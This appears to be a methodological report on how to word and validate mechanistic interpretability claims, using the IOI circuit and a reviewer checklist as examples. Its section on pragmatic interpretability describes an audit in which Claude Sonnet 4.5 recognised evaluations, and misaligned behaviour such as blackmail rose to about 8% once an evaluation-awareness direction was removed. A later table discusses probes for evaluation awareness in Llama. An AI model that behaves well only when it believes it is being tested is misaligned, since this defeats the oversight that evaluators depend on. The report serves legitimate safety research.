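A single study can support one claim about a model and leave another open. The last step in making or judging a mechanistic claim is to word it so that it states only what the tests support.

Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, developed a method for doing this in psychology and education. On Kane's account, researchers validate a claim about a score, not the test itself, and more ambitious claims need more support. They first set out each inference that leads from the score to a decision, then check the evidence for each one. *Validation of educational assessments* describes four such inferences. Suppose that a trainee doctor practises a procedure on a simulator. The examiners assume that:

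1. their marks accurately record what the trainee did;
2. a few attempts show how well the trainee generally does on the simulator;
3. someone who does well on the simulator will do well with patients;
4. the result is a good enough reason to let the trainee work unsupervised.

Any of these can fail while the others hold. Kane adds that evidence for an interpretation does not by itself justify a use, because a use has consequences. A detector might measure lying fairly well and still be unfit to end conversations automatically if most of its alarms are false. The method leaves researchers to choose their own tests, and *The interpretation-use argument* cites a criticism that this flexibility makes the method impractical.

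### An audit of causal claims

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, examined whether interpretability papers set out their inferences. They focus on identification, meaning whether the evidence singles out one explanation. A validation measure such as faithfulness records what happened when researchers intervened, while an identification assumption is a reason to think that the result reveals this mechanism and not another. For example, the three-edge IOI circuit usually chooses the right name, but it does so through a head that works against the right name in the full model.

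Lin and Liu first audited ten papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, probes and related methods. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some of them. Five treated a validation measure as support for a causal claim without saying what else the claim required. One person did all the coding, and the papers were not a random sample.

Two people then coded 30 papers and again found no such section. But they had only the titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could not have seen such a section in the body of a paper. They also agreed poorly on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions (0.26, where 1 is perfect agreement). The number of papers that substituted a validation measure for identification was 19 or 26, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements. The audit is decent evidence of a habit in some well-known papers, but it doesn't show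 how common the habit is.

Lin and Liu propose that every paper should:

1. say in the abstract whether it makes a causal claim or reports an association;
2. name the strategy that identifies the cause;
3. list the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons for believing each one;
4. test each core assumption, show how the result changes if it is false, or say what finding would count against it;
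5. explain how the conclusions would change if the main assumptions failed.

For the IOI paper, they list three assumptions: the circuit contains every route to the answer, patching does not activate other routes, and the logit difference captures the behaviour. Their criticism of Wang and colleagues is partly unfair, because Wang and colleagues did test the first assumption and reported sets of heads whose removal made the circuit and the model differ greatly. Listing the third assumption is more useful, because readers would have been less likely to overlook the limits of the logit difference if those limits had appeared in a numbered list.

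Lee and colleagues apply a similar standard to whole families of methods. They rate probing as reproducible but only possibly falsifiable or predictive, and none of the four families they consider meets all three criteria.

### Grading the IOI circuit

Mechanistic Validity, a framework that appeared online by May 2026 without named authors, gives more detailed instructions. It sorts the evidence for a circuit into five types of validity. The table shows the ratings from its *Case Study* of the IOI circuit.

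| Type | Question | Rating | A main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construct | Is the named mechanism a coherent thing? | Partial | Whether the circuit is specific to its task |
| Internal | Do these components cause the behaviour? | Causally suggestive | Effects of ablation on other tasks |
| External | Does the finding hold in other settings? | Weak | Other models and kinds of intervention |
| Measurement | Are the scores reliable? | Partial | No confidence interval for the 87% |
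| Interpretive | Does the evidence justify the explanation? | Strong | Other circuits that might fit as well |

Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts* then places each claim on one of five tiers. A "proposed" claim, like most probe results, has a measurement but no causal test. It becomes "causally suggestive" when ablating the components does more damage than ablating random ones. It is "mechanistically supported" if the components also reproduce the behaviour on their own and matter less to other tasks. A "triangulated" claim has support from methods with different assumptions. The top tier, "validated (within scope)", requires an account of what every component does and a new quantitative prediction that proved correct. The main example of a validated claim comes from a toy model that learned modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock.

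The weakest type of evidence limits a claim's tier, so a high faithfulness score cannot make up for a missing test of specificity. Two verdicts fall outside the tiers, "underdetermined", when several explanations fit the evidence equally well, and "disconfirmed".

The case study rates the IOI circuit as "causally suggestive", close to the next tier. This seems about right for the three-step procedure, but the case study is unreliable on details. It gives 87% for both the performance that the circuit recovers and the drop after ablating it, whereas Wang and colleagues' figure is for the performance recovered. It reports that ablating one name mover lowered the logit difference by about 1.2, but Wang and colleagues found that knocking out all three lowered it by only 5%, or about 0.18. It also lists GPT-2 Medium as untested, although Merullo and colleagues had studied the task in that model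 in 2023.

Mechanistic Validity doesn't apply its own rules consistently either. It says a claim cannot rise above "proposed" unless researchers said in advance what result would count against it. The case study acknowledges that nobody did this for the IOI circuit, but still places it one tier above "proposed". The paper ranks the Greater-Than circuit higher still, as an example of a mechanistically supported claim, although that circuit failed all three tests by Shi and colleagues. The five questions are useful for finding gaps in a study, but the tiers are not yet precise enough to compare one circuit with another.

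### Checking every step of a procedure

A more exact standard is possible when researchers can write the proposed mechanism as a program. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, divide the network and the program into matching steps. Let $t_i(x)$ be the network's activations after step $i$ on input $x$, and $h_i$ the program's step $i$. A function $\alpha_i$ translates activations into the program's terms, such as "the repeated name is John". The program's step is accurate if

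$$\Pr_{x \sim D}\big[\alpha_i(t_i(x)) = h_i(\alpha_{i-1}(t_{i-1}(x)))\big] \ge 1 - \epsilon$$

where $D$ is the set of inputs and $\epsilon$ the error rate that researchers will accept. There are four requirements, which Palumbo and colleagues call axioms:

- Each step of the program should match the network when it starts from the network's own previous state.
- All the steps up to any point should match when the program runs from the beginning.
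- Replacing one step of the network with the program's version should leave the output unchanged.
- Replacing all the steps up to any point should leave the output unchanged too.

The second and fourth requirements are necessary because errors can accumulate. If each of ten steps is wrong on a different 5% of inputs, every step looks accurate by itself, but the whole program could be wrong on half of all inputs. Palumbo and colleagues point out that the original analysis of modular addition, which Mechanistic Validity places in its top tier, contained evidence similar to what is needed for the first and third requirements, but not for the other two.

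Palumbo and colleagues also applied the axioms to a small model that decides whether a logical formula with five variables can be true. The model first reads the formula's clauses and then tries different combinations of true and false for the variables. Researchers can estimate each error rate from a sample of inputs, so the checks take little compute. Palumbo and colleagues consider them necessary but perhaps not sufficient.

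The axioms would not resolve the ambiguity of the IOI templates. John is both the repeated name and the giver in every prompt, so researchers could translate the same activation as "repeated" or as "giver" and get the same error rate. A low $\epsilon$ means that a program fits the network closely on $D$, but researchers still have to argue that $D$ represents the ability. Kane's method starts with that argument, so it complements the axioms.

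### Is there a true mechanism to find?

All these standards assume that a claim about a circuit can be wrong, but researchers disagree about what would make it wrong. Realists think that a trained model contains a real mechanism, and that an explanation is wrong if it describes a different one. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines the field in realist terms, as the study of explanations that consist of real entities and causes.

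Kästner and Crook make the best argument for realism in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*. Developers cannot test a system on every input, so to anticipate its behaviour on new ones, they need to know how its parts work together. For example, the image model CLIP classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. Ordinary testing would not have predicted this mistake, but it was easy to explain once researchers had found neurons that respond to both images and text.

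The evidence may never single out one mechanism, as Méloux and colleagues found with tiny networks in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025). The CLIP example also supports a weaker conclusion than realists want, because knowing about some of the neurons was enough to explain the mistake without a complete account of the model.

Operationalists avoid the problem by defining a circuit as whatever a stated method returns, much as the physicist Percy Bridgman defined length by the operations for measuring it. Under this definition, claims are easy to check, and two methods that return different circuits don't contradict each other. It also describes many results accurately, because a circuit depends so much on the prompts, the ablation and even the rule for breaking ties.

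However, a method can return something when there is nothing to find. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in emotional situations, and found "activity" that seemed to predict the situations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar result for a language model with random weights. A simple probe could partly predict whether film reviews were positive or negative, although the model had learned nothing. An operationalist can add a comparison with random weights to the method, but the reason to add it is that a finding should be about something the model has learned.

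Operationalism also gives researchers no reason to resolve disagreements. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes two studies that gave contradictory accounts of how a network produced the same behaviour. A third study found that both accounts were partly right and that differences in method had made them impossible to compare. Under operationalism, each account would have been true by definition, so there would have been no reason to look for that explanation.

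### The pragmatic view and its proxies

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post from Google DeepMind, Nanda and colleagues call on more researchers who share their goals to take a pragmatic approach, but they do not think attempts to reverse-engineer whole networks should stop. They would judge research by its success on proxy tasks, which are measurable goals that stand in for a real aim such as detecting deception in future models.

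Their main example is an audit of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, but it had also become much better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from its activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts and only partly understood what was happening in the model. By contrast, Nanda and colleagues spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and learned little from measuring how accurately these reproduced a model's activations. They learned more by testing whether probes built from the autoencoders' features worked better on new kinds of data, and found that the probes mostly did not.

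Proxy tasks have construct validity problems too. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) gives the formal condition that replacing the real treatment or outcome with a proxy must leave the causal effect unchanged. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge the danger with the example of a lie detector that flags only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". Such a detector could do very well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception.

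The audit of Sonnet 4.5 has the same weakness. Several directions stopped the model from mentioning tests but did not make it more likely to blackmail anyone, so the absence of such mentions was a poor measure of whether the steering had worked. Some of the 8% could also be a side effect of the steering, so without further evidence it should not be read as an estimate of how often the model would misbehave with users. Joshi and colleagues argue that pragmatists therefore still need causal inference to specify when success on a proxy should carry over.

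Another objection is that proxy tasks may draw researchers away from understanding models. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* warns that if researchers must beat simpler methods on a chosen measure, they will abandon work that explains a model without improving the score. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* doubts that Newton or Darwin could have predicted how their theories would be useful. Nanda and colleagues reply that a proxy task can test understanding. In one such task, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and challenged others to discover it.

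The pragmatic standard is right for deployment claims, where a prediction has to hold in use. It cannot settle a claim about an algorithm, because steering may succeed for reasons unrelated to the proposed procedure. Claims about algorithms and capabilities are false if the model does something other than what they describe, so some form of realism is hard to avoid when assessing them. A template claim needs little more than an operational definition and a good baseline.

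A dispute about patching shows why it helps to state the goal of an explanation. In 2023, Makelov and colleagues warned that some patches change a model's output through normally dormant pathways, so the resulting explanation misrepresents the mechanism. Wu and colleagues replied that their method could still predict and control the model's behaviour. Both sides could be right, because they had different goals.

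### Two findings at four strengths

The IOI finding has different support at each strength of claim:

| Strength | Wording | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template | On these 15 templates, 26 heads account for most of GPT-2 small's preference for the right name over the wrong one | Supported | With the other heads ablated, the logit difference was only 0.46 lower |
| Algorithm | The heads detect the repeated name, turn attention away from it and copy the other name | Partly supported | Changing the signals had the expected effects, but the procedure has no answer when both names are repeated |
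| Capability | GPT-2 small uses these heads to work out who receives something | Untested | The studies of new wordings did not check whether the heads follow the recipient when repetition points to the other person |
| Deployment | The heads' activity predicts the model's mistakes in ordinary text | Untested | Researchers studied the circuit's errors only on templated prompts |

Existing evidence can make an untested claim more or less likely to be true. The last two claims look doubtful because the circuit relies heavily on the position of names and reproduced only 15.2% of the model's errors on the templates.

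The second example is the claim that a probe detects evaluation awareness in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Strength | Wording | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template | A probe separates these benchmark questions from these users' messages | Supported | It classified at least 98.8% of each group correctly |
| Algorithm | Llama uses the probe's direction to judge whether a conversation is a test | Partly supported | With a similar probe, steering towards deployment had more effect than a random direction, but steering towards evaluation did not clearly do so |
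| Capability | A probe trained on both formats detects when Llama recognises a test | Untested | It has not faced clearly labelled evaluation and deployment prompts from new datasets |
| Deployment | The probe warns developers when good behaviour in a test will not carry over to users | Untested | Devbunova did not compare its scores with behaviour in use |

The standard probe's results on the rewritten messages suggest that it detects format, so "untested" would be too generous a verdict on the capability-level claim. But "disconfirmed" might be too strong, because the labels on those messages are doubtful. A reviewer should ask for clearer message labels before choosing between the two verdicts.

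### A checklist for reviewers

Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can make a study look more rigorous than it is. The checklist in this report is for finding missing evidence, and a study that passes every item could still be wrong.

1. **Find the strongest claim in the title or abstract.** Decide whether it concerns a template, an algorithm, a capability or deployment, and judge the evidence against that claim.
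2. **Look for a simpler rule.** If it gives the same answer on every prompt, ask for prompts on which the answers differ.
3. **Ask what the researchers predicted in advance.** *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* recommends registering a prediction before generating the test data.
4. **Ask whether other reasonable choices would change the result.** These include the prompts, the ablation and the threshold. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) combines seven such choices.
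5. **Check the baselines.** The same analysis of a network with random weights should find much less, and a random circuit of the same size should do much worse.
6. **Ask what else the ablation damages.** At least one comparison should use a different ability in the same format.
7. **Ask for results on new data and on the model's errors.** A probe should face datasets from sources that played no part in its training.
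8. **For a claim about use, ask for a fixed threshold and the number of false alarms.** The method should also face a simpler alternative, such as reading what the model wrote.
9. **If the evidence falls short, consider changing the wording before asking for more experiments.** As Mechanistic Validity's *Design Principles* points out, a causally suggestive finding is a real result, and researchers do not have to call it validated to publish it.
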